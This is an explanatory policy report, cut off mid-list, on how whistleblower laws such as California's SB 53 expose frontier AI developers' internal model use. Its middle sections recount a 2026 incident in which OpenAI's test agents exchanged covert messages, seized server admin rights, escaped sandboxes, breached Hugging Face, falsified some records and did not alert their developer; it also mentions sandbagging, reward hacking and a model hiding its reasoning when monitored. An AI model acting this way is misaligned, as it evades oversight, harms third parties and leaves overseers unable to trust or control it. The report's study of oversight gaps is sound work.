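# Whistleblower Protections as a Window into Frontier AI Developers' Internal AI Use

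## What outsiders can learn about a developer's internal AI use

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to punish people who report wrongdoing or danger at work. Most are general, but legislators have begun to write or extend them for the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, combines whistleblower rules with duties to disclose safety information. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, a general law from 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Supporters of these protections often point out that AI companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can examine them, and that outsiders hear little about it.

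### Internal use and its risks

Internal use, which many writers call internal deployment, is a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, whether or not it ever releases them. It goes beyond trying a model out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a model in internal use as one that already performs tasks and generates value, but only for the organisation that built it. Staff use such models to write software, analyse experiments and help design the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. A model can do this work while its developer is still testing and retraining it, so internal use may have no clear start date.

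Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic then gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. An outside evaluator had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. The February date for Mythos Preview is public because Anthropic included it in the model's system card, which describes the model's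 abilities and risks.

An internal model is often a less restricted version of the one customers eventually get. Developers keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters and comply with any request, for research and for measuring what a model can do in the worst case. Internal models may also read the company's private code, launch training runs and work close to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it.

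Delaney and colleagues sort the dangers by who causes them. An employee, perhaps working with a foreign government or a criminal group, could use an unrestricted model to carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, or could steal the weights. The model could also misbehave without being asked to, for instance by deliberately underperforming in safety tests or by corrupting the data and code that train its successor. That corruption could compound across generations of models and be hard to detect. They base this argument on the access that models and staff have, not on past harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adds in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company holds them.

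When a model is released publicly, customers, journalists, independent researchers and rival firms may notice faults without the developer's help. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, and information leaves the company only when the company chooses or has to disclose it. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must file trial protocols and results before and during testing.

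### What developers must disclose

Until recently, developers had almost no obligation to tell outsiders about their internal AI use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, could still propose that companies might offer governments transparency about internal systems in return for energy and better security.

SB 53 made part of that mandatory. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious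 injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct amounting to a crime such as murder or theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

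Four kinds of document come out of the law, and they differ a good deal in who gets to read them.

| Document | Who writes it | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Standing document, with a review at least once a year | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Before or at the moment a new or substantially modified model goes to third parties | Everyone, apart from redactions |
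| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | OES; exempt from public-records requests |

The framework is the only public document that must address internal use. A large developer must describe in it how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper object that the law does not define "extensively", which leaves each company to judge when the review applies. The law also sets no minimum standard for the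 safeguards, although a developer that violates its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the company's procedures, but it need not include which models the company is currently running internally or what they have access to.

Transparency reports are more specific, but they are required only when a developer deploys a model, which the California Legislature defines as making it available to a third party for use. Internal use does not count, and neither does giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation. A report on Mythos Preview was therefore due when the cybersecurity partners received the model in April. For the six weeks before that, the public received no information specific to Mythos Preview under SB 53.

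The summaries sent to OES were supposed to fill this gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before its passage, called them particularly important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". According to the analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments for internally used models. Amendments in September 2025 replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries. In the same round of changes, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

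The Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that disclosing such assessments could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Business groups wanted even more caution, warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain whatever OES held. Delaney and colleagues, who favour detailed reporting, also recommend that the part about defences against malicious insiders go to regulators in a confidential annex, since it could help those insiders evade the defences. They consider the part about misbehaving models more suitable for a public summary. SB 53 does not distinguish between the two, and it does not provide for even an aggregated public version of what OES receives about internal use.

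OES itself receives only the company's summary of an assessment, not the evaluation data behind it, and Kwon and Casper find that the law provides no independent way to check the summary against the data. They also doubt that the summaries are frequent enough. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools in February, so the next summary OES receives would describe an outdated version.

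Incident reports must state whether the event was associated with internal use, so a serious failure inside a company should reach OES even if the model never goes on sale. But the threshold for reporting is high, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report require actual harm: theft or alteration of model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most near misses would go unreported unless they fit that last description. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From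 2027, OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, anonymised and aggregated.

Other jurisdictions have not gone much further. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, repeats most of California's duties and adds a register of large developers, but not of the models they run internally. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to send detailed reports on their models to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules for such models. These reports cover a model's use in developing other models, but a company doesn't have to send one until it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that while a model stays in-house, European regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

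### Employees as the remaining source

The company writes all of these documents, and those that deal most directly with internal risks and failures are also confidential. Outside auditors could provide a check, but SB 53 only requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties. That leaves employees as a check. They are still on the company's payroll, but one who has read the full assessment behind a summary, or who was present when a model evaded its monitoring, can give an official information that the company did not write or edit.

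Whistleblowing is when someone inside an organisation reports wrongdoing or danger to a person who might act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a journalist. A report is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it, which depends on who makes the report, what it concerns and who receives it. Such punishment is called retaliation and can mean dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or a lawsuit. Staff at AI companies may have a lot of money at stake because they take much of their pay in shares or similar rights. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

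On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems and safeguards, but had only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked the companies to give up such agreements for risk-related concerns, tolerate open criticism, and create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

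Arguments that outsiders depend on insiders usually start from the "Right to Warn" letter, which says that employees are "among the few people" who can hold the companies accountable "so long as there is no effective government oversight". Since then, California has begun requiring large developers to publish a framework and send regular summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). It is unclear whether this amounts to effective oversight of internal use, since OES can verify so little.

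California's official statements are milder. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 describe whistleblower protections and "public-facing information sharing" as key instruments of transparency, without ranking them. The bill drew on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In passages quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the experts say that AI companies hold "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks" and suggest that protection might extend to good-faith reports of dangers that break no law. These statements support getting information out of companies by several routes, including whistleblowing.

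*Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign post by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), goes further, describing employees as "often the first—and potentially only—people" in a position to spot dangerous developments. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), co-written by the group's founder, Karl Koch, reports that whistleblowers in other industries bring 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The comparison is useful, but it supports a weaker claim than the campaign's, since most fraud still surfaces in other ways. Fraud is also a familiar offence that an accountant can recognise from a false invoice, whereas Ganz and Koch stress that the risks of frontier AI are novel and that the law has not caught up with them.

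Bullock and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, call whistleblowers "a key source of information". They note that by mid-2025 the United States had made almost none of the alternatives mandatory, including safety evaluations before release, third-party audits and incident reporting. SB 53 has since added some of the missing requirements, but their argument does not depend on a lack of regulation. They point out that securities trading is heavily regulated and well understood, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

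*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published in late 2025 by the AI news outlet Transformer, comes closer than any source quoted so far to calling whistleblowers the main window into internal AI use. It describes whistleblowing as "likely the only way" for the public, regulators and even AI workers to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards, and whistleblowers as "vital to identifying dangers from internal deployment". The first statement is stronger, but it concerns voluntary standards. SB 53 was about to make large developers' frameworks binding, though someone would still have to be able to tell whether a company follows its framework.

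An alternative to whistleblowing is regular, detailed risk reporting by the companies themselves, which Delaney and colleagues describe as possibly "one of the few mechanisms available" for catching internal risks before they do harm. Choosing between the two is partly a question of trust. A company has the complete data and can report on a schedule, but it has reasons to present itself well. An employee has less at stake in the company's reputation but may see only a small part of the work.

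Kwon and Casper are the most doubtful about relying on insiders, though they acknowledge that a single insider can matter a great deal. They write that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in violation of the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it. But an insider has to notice a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept a career risk that legal protection does not remove. A report about one failure also gives officials no picture of normal operations to compare it with.

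## What employees can and cannot see

Employees can report a problem only if they notice it and recognise it as a problem. This can be difficult at an AI company, where each team sees only part of the work and AI models do much of it with nobody watching.

### Who sees what

What employees can see depends mostly on their jobs. The division below is rough, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs.

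| Staff | What they can observe | What they may have to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluators | Test results, and tests that someone shortened or skipped | Who already uses the model, and what it has access to |
| Infrastructure and security staff | Logs, alerts, outages and access rights | Whether strange activity is an approved experiment, an attack or a misbehaving model |
| Researchers | How much work AI models do, and how closely anyone checks it | What the company has told regulators |
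| Policy and legal staff | Public commitments and confidential filings | Whether engineers keep to them |
| Managers | Decisions to skip a step, and the reasons | Technical details that their staff left out |

Some breaches become visible only when people in different jobs compare what they know. For example, a developer might promise in its frontier AI framework to test whether each model can help build biological weapons before staff use it extensively, then skip the test for one model. An evaluator knows that nobody ran the test, and a researcher knows that hundreds of colleagues use the model every day, but it may be that neither knows what the company promised. SB 53 makes such breaches easier to spot because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks, where any employee can read the promise. But the risk summaries for OES remain confidential, so an evaluator who suspects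 that one misstates the test results cannot check unless a colleague shares it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a long task by itself. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software, and had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. Nobody told them to attack another company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

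Most of what outsiders know about who noticed what comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. METR did not check that part of the report because OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's remit.

The first signs came in May, during training, when agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Some also reached the internet without permission. Around 26 May, what OpenAI calls "an internal team" observed both behaviours.

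On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, but in OpenAI's account, responders found evidence of this only in July.

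Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity brought the server down. After an alert on 5 July, responders this time found that someone or something had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed or understand what it meant for agents to be communicating. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

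Agents had regained internet access by 8 July and broke out of their sandboxes on 9 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's chronology contains no record of an alert, or of staff noticing the activity, during those days.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its AI-assisted monitoring. Its staff shut the agents out and informed law enforcement. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could tell that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

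On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs within about six hours. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's server. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. SB 53 did not require it to do so, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

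In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true only in a narrow sense, because staff came across the Hugging Face break-in while investigating something else, a week after it had ended. The 19 July alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which the August report treats as a separate incident.

Much of the sequence was public before OpenAI published its report. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) drew on people familiar with the investigation and dated the escape to about 9 July. A spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not name any, and OpenAI's report later matched the main dates.

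### Why staff did not connect the signs

By the end of June, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board in use: the team that came across it in May and the responders who handled the June alert. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, later wrote of early July that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When the technology magazine WIRED asked why staff who knew had not told him and other leaders, a spokesperson repeated that an earlier response would have been possible with hindsight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

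Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR does not say whether the researchers knew this at the time or learned it during the investigation.

One likely reason is that each sign had an ordinary explanation. Models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, which is called reward hacking, and OpenAI describes fighting it as a constant effort. A team that saw an agent cheating in May may have considered it a routine training problem. In June, suspicious network activity came from a test of hacking ability, where some is expected. In July, the responders faced a compromised server and a flaw, and they fixed the flaw. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

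Staff may also have lacked clear instructions. OpenAI plans to set rules on which kinds of model behaviour employees must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may pause an experiment. It already had an incident response plan, but says this part needs more detail. All three alerts also fell on a weekend, according to the dates OpenAI gives, and one came the day after the 4 July holiday.

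Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". That seems fair for 27 June, when staff understood what the agents were doing and let the run continue. The May sighting is harder to judge because OpenAI has not explained how the team interpreted it or whom they told.

Some employees had noticed a more general weakness. The Straits Times' reprint of a New York Times article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two employees warned top executives months before the incident. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the article's description of their emails, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives replied that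 the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say no new security measures followed.

These two people did not need to know about the message board. Employees can often spot a missing safeguard more easily than the incident it would have caught, because the gap is there every day and they can describe it without reading logs. One of Reuters' sources likewise said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, though Reuters could not establish a link to the escape. Five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) said that staff had raised internal concerns about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what happens when models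 can cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on.

Managers can dismiss a general warning more easily than a specific one. Before July, the two employees could warn that something might go wrong, but they could not point to a company whose servers OpenAI's agents had broken into.

### Secrecy between teams

AI companies limit who may use or study some of their models. OpenAI says that only "a small number" of its personnel used the research model behind most of the break-in. It had trained that model to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A security engineer who knew this might have taken the message board more seriously, but OpenAI does not say whether the responders knew. Developers can also restrict a model because it has caused trouble. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the research model, moved it to restricted storage and cut off researchers'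 access.

Restricting access to a model makes sense because it reduces the danger of the insider theft and misuse that Delaney and colleagues describe. But it also leaves fewer people who could notice that the model behaves strangely or that its developers have skipped a safeguard. The company can also more easily work out who talked, which may discourage the few who did see something from speaking up.

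Secrecy also limits what investigators can publish when a company invites them in. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work. OpenAI could still remove non-public information from what they published, and it removed some context on how the research model was trained and used. An employee on another team may get less access than the investigators did.

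A team that tracks risks across the whole company can make up for some of this. OpenAI had one, Preparedness, which monitored catastrophic risks. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups. This could put more people with safety duties close to the daily work, but it could also leave nobody responsible for combining their observations. OpenAI still has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different departments and a board committee on safety, but both depend on the information others bring to them.

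### Too much to read

The ExploitGym runs that began in July involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and four people familiar with its practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

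OpenAI found that the break-in did not improve the agents' scores, so an evaluator who looked only at scores had no reason to suspect it. The detailed records did contain evidence. Agents often wrote openly in their reasoning that they were cheating, and OpenAI later found that some kinds of cheating had become more common during the research model's training. But it found this by searching millions of records with automated tools after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

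METR's three investigators faced the same problem on a smaller scale. They had about 1,300 records, many millions of words or word fragments long, and had to have AI agents read most of them. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. METR did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, although the cases METR found were easy to spot.

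Still, software can make large records usable. Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but the company had focused this monitoring on staff's use of coding agents and much less on research and testing. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate with hindsight, and it may be generous, but it suggests people missed the escape partly because OpenAI had chosen to focus its monitoring elsewhere.

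The method may also become less reliable. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted in a letter of 9 September that OpenAI described its new GPT-6 Astra model as "less monitorable" and disclosed signs that the model hid its reasoning when aware it was being monitored. Safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, warned that the changes could make a similar investigation harder. Even an employee with full access to the records might then be unable to find out what a model had done.

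### Fewer human witnesses

*The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that only a handful of roughly 1,200 AI agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment, and most of those carried on. By contrast, if a company asked 700 people to break into another firm, some would probably refuse, and one might call the police.

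This matters more as AI takes over work that employees used to do. Amodei's figure, that AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, is the clearest public indication of how far this has gone, but it does not show how closely people review that code. An engineer who reviews each change carefully can later describe what went into it. If the engineer only checks that the program runs, or another model does the review, there may be nobody who can. The figure also covers only code, so it does not show how often AI does other parts of research, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results or deciding what to try next.

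Companies could train models to report misconduct by other models, or set some models to watch the rest. OpenAI plans to do the latter, with automated monitors that cover every task in which a model has access to tools and notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Such a system could give a few people much better information than the on-call staff had in June. But they would mostly see what the monitors flagged, and the company decides what the monitors look for.

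### Whether a few people are enough

One reply is that a report needs only one person with the right information. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, the unusual network activity and the test that produced both. Two employees were enough to identify the lack of monitoring. In a separate case, a small group of users caught problems that formal tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes "limited internal use" of a model built for long tasks, during which the company saw new kinds of failure and paused access. KQED reports that this model had escaped its sandbox and posted material on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI wrote new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

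Frontier research also still requires many people to run and secure the computing clusters, prepare the tests and deal with failures. A model that misbehaves on a large scale is likely to disrupt systems that other teams depend on. In early July, the agents exposed their activity by overloading a shared server. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, its response involved teams from across the company, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. It would have been hard to keep the incident secret from all of them.

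This reply is strongest when people at the company know about a problem and choose to hide it. Someone has to make that decision, others usually have to carry it out, and any of them could report it. The reply is weaker when nobody has recognised what a model did. From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI had hundreds of employees who might have been willing to report that its agents had broken into another company, but as far as OpenAI's own account shows, none of them knew.

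## Which reports SB 53 protects

An employee who has noticed a problem still needs to know whether the law protects a report about it. In California this depends mainly on section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added. That section protects a report only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Is the employer a frontier developer?
2. Is the person a covered employee, meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents"?
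3. Does the employee have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a problem of the right kind?
4. Is that problem either a violation of SB 53's transparency duties, or a catastrophic risk that creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety"?
5. Does the report go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem?

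An employee who fails this test may still have protection under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force. That law covers every employee in every industry, but it protects only reports of legal violations.

### Which companies the law applies to

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 computing operations, so its staff can have protection long before it releases anything. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other modifications.

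Outsiders can't easily check which developers have crossed this threshold, because SB 53 does not require them to publish how much computing they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is now incomplete, because researchers who track these laws also count Google and Anthropic among the companies that SB 53 governs, and both are far above the revenue threshold for large frontier developers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

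Employees of smaller frontier developers have fewer kinds of violations to report, because only large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework or send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments. The rules on reports of danger are the same for both.

### Who counts as a covered employee

The word "employee" leaves out many people who work on frontier models. California's whistleblower law is part of the Labor Code, which LawAI reads as governing only people whose employment contract is under California law. An employee in a London office may have to rely on local law instead. The law also excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them for safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

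Outside evaluators have no protection either, whether they make a report themselves or assist a government investigation. This would include METR's investigators, who worked at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident. Contractors and evaluators may report a critical safety incident to OES as members of the public, but SB 53 would not stop a developer from ending their work in response. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are employees.

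Even among employees, it is unclear who is "covered". LawAI explains that the term could be read broadly to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident and security staff help to prevent it. It could also be read to include only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but says a court may have to decide.

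The argument for including security staff relies on a small difference between two definitions. The California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" once for the incidents that companies must report and again for the whistleblower rules:

| | Incidents that companies must report | Incidents that determine who is a covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| Models concerned | Frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 operations | Foundation models, with no minimum amount of computing |
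| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Also if it results in damage to or loss of property |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Included | Included |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

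A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so the whistleblower rules also apply to a frontier developer's smaller models. The rules could cover an employee who works only on protecting a smaller model's weights, even if a theft would cost money but injure nobody.

The broader definition lets more people report but does not expand what they may report. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them to cause $20 million of damage. The company has no duty to report this to OES as a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt. The staff who guard the weights are probably covered employees. However, section 1107.1 protects their report only if they reasonably believe that the theft creates a danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company violated a transparency duty, for example by ignoring the security measures in its framework.

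LawAI says one advantage of limiting the group is that reports should be better informed, because the people responsible for these risks are probably the best placed to judge them. This is plausible for a warning that requires a technical forecast, but people with other jobs may see a problem first. For example, the OpenAI team that noticed agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 may have had no formal responsibility for safety incidents.

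Some employees prepare transparency reports or check the company's compliance with SB 53 but have no responsibility for safety incidents. As LawAI points out, the restriction means that section 1107.1 does not clearly cover them, even though one of the section's purposes is to protect reports of exactly the violations they might discover. These employees can use section 1102.5 instead.

A developer must inform covered employees of their rights in one of two ways. It can send each of them a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it, and the notice would later be useful evidence that the company considered them covered. Or it can display a notice at the workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, which leaves existing office staff to work out for themselves whether the notice applies to them.

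### How sure an employee has to be

SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. California already used this standard for reports of legal violations, and LawAI considers it friendly to whistleblowers. Without it, the law would be of little use at companies where each team sees only part of the work. For example, an evaluator who finds no trace of a safety test that the company promised may have reasonable cause to believe that nobody ran it, even if another team did.

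Reporting a suspicion without evidence is riskier. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting process. Employees may use it if they believe "in good faith" that their information indicates a danger or violation. Good faith mainly requires honesty, but the reasonable cause required by section 1107.1 also needs some basis in fact. LawAI warns that an employee could correctly use the internal process to report an honest hunch, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and then have no claim under section 1107.1.

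### Reports of danger

Before SB 53, California's general whistleblower law protected reports of illegal conduct but not reports of dangers that broke no law. SB 53's largest change for whistleblowers is therefore its protection for reports of danger, which applies only to covered employees.

SB 53 covers internal use. It defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Because deployment covers only third-party access, "use" has to include what the developer's own staff do with the model. "Storage" covers a model that nobody is running but whose weights someone could steal. A covered employee does not have to wait for the developer to release the model, or even plan to, before reporting a risk.

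However, a catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property. LawAI argues that this threshold will discourage people from reporting, because the risks of frontier AI are new and nobody can estimate the likely harm with much confidence. A security engineer might have good reason to think that an internal model could attack a hospital's computers, but not know whether the attack would seriously hurt ten patients or five hundred. LawAI adds that the wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report, even if the company is doing nothing about it.

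The reasonable-cause standard makes this somewhat less harsh. The engineer would need only reasonable grounds to believe there was a material risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, without having to prove it would happen. Still, a person deciding whether to risk their job would have to guess how a court might later judge such a forecast.

The $1 billion alternative may also protect fewer reports than it seems to. Large property losses can make a risk catastrophic, but section 1107.1 also requires the resulting danger to be "to the public health or safety". A model that could steal a billion dollars from banks without physically endangering anyone might pose a catastrophic risk without meeting the health or safety requirement.

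All of the harm must also come from a single incident. LawAI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. This might not count as a catastrophic risk, although the total harm would be well above the threshold.

Finally, the incident must involve a kind of model behaviour that SB 53 lists. A cyberattack or serious crime counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI reads this as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, however large. That would exclude part of the insider threat that Delaney and colleagues describe, such as an employee who uses an unrestricted internal model to attack a power grid. LawAI's reading may exclude too much in some cases. If the employee only chose a target and left an agent to work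 alone for two days, a court could find that the attack had no meaningful human supervision.

SB 53 excludes some risks even if they are large enough to qualify, including risks from lawful federal government activity and from information available in a similar form without a foundation model. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Staff who work on government projects may therefore have less protection than colleagues who use the same model for other work.

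Despite these limits, employees' reports of danger are useful because, as LawAI notes, SB 53 does not require a company to report a specific and substantial danger as such. If a danger arises between two of the company's summaries to OES, or the company has not assessed it, the state may hear of it only from an employee.

The Legislature also provided that courts should construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". This supports a broader reading of unclear phrases, such as "responsible for" in the definition of a covered employee. It is much less likely to broaden the numerical thresholds or the single-incident rule, whose wording leaves little room for interpretation.

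### Reports of violations

An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 does not have to show that anyone could die. It is enough to have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke one of its transparency duties, several of which apply to internal use. A protected report could allege, for example, that:

- a large developer broke its own framework by letting staff use a model extensively before the safety review that the framework describes;
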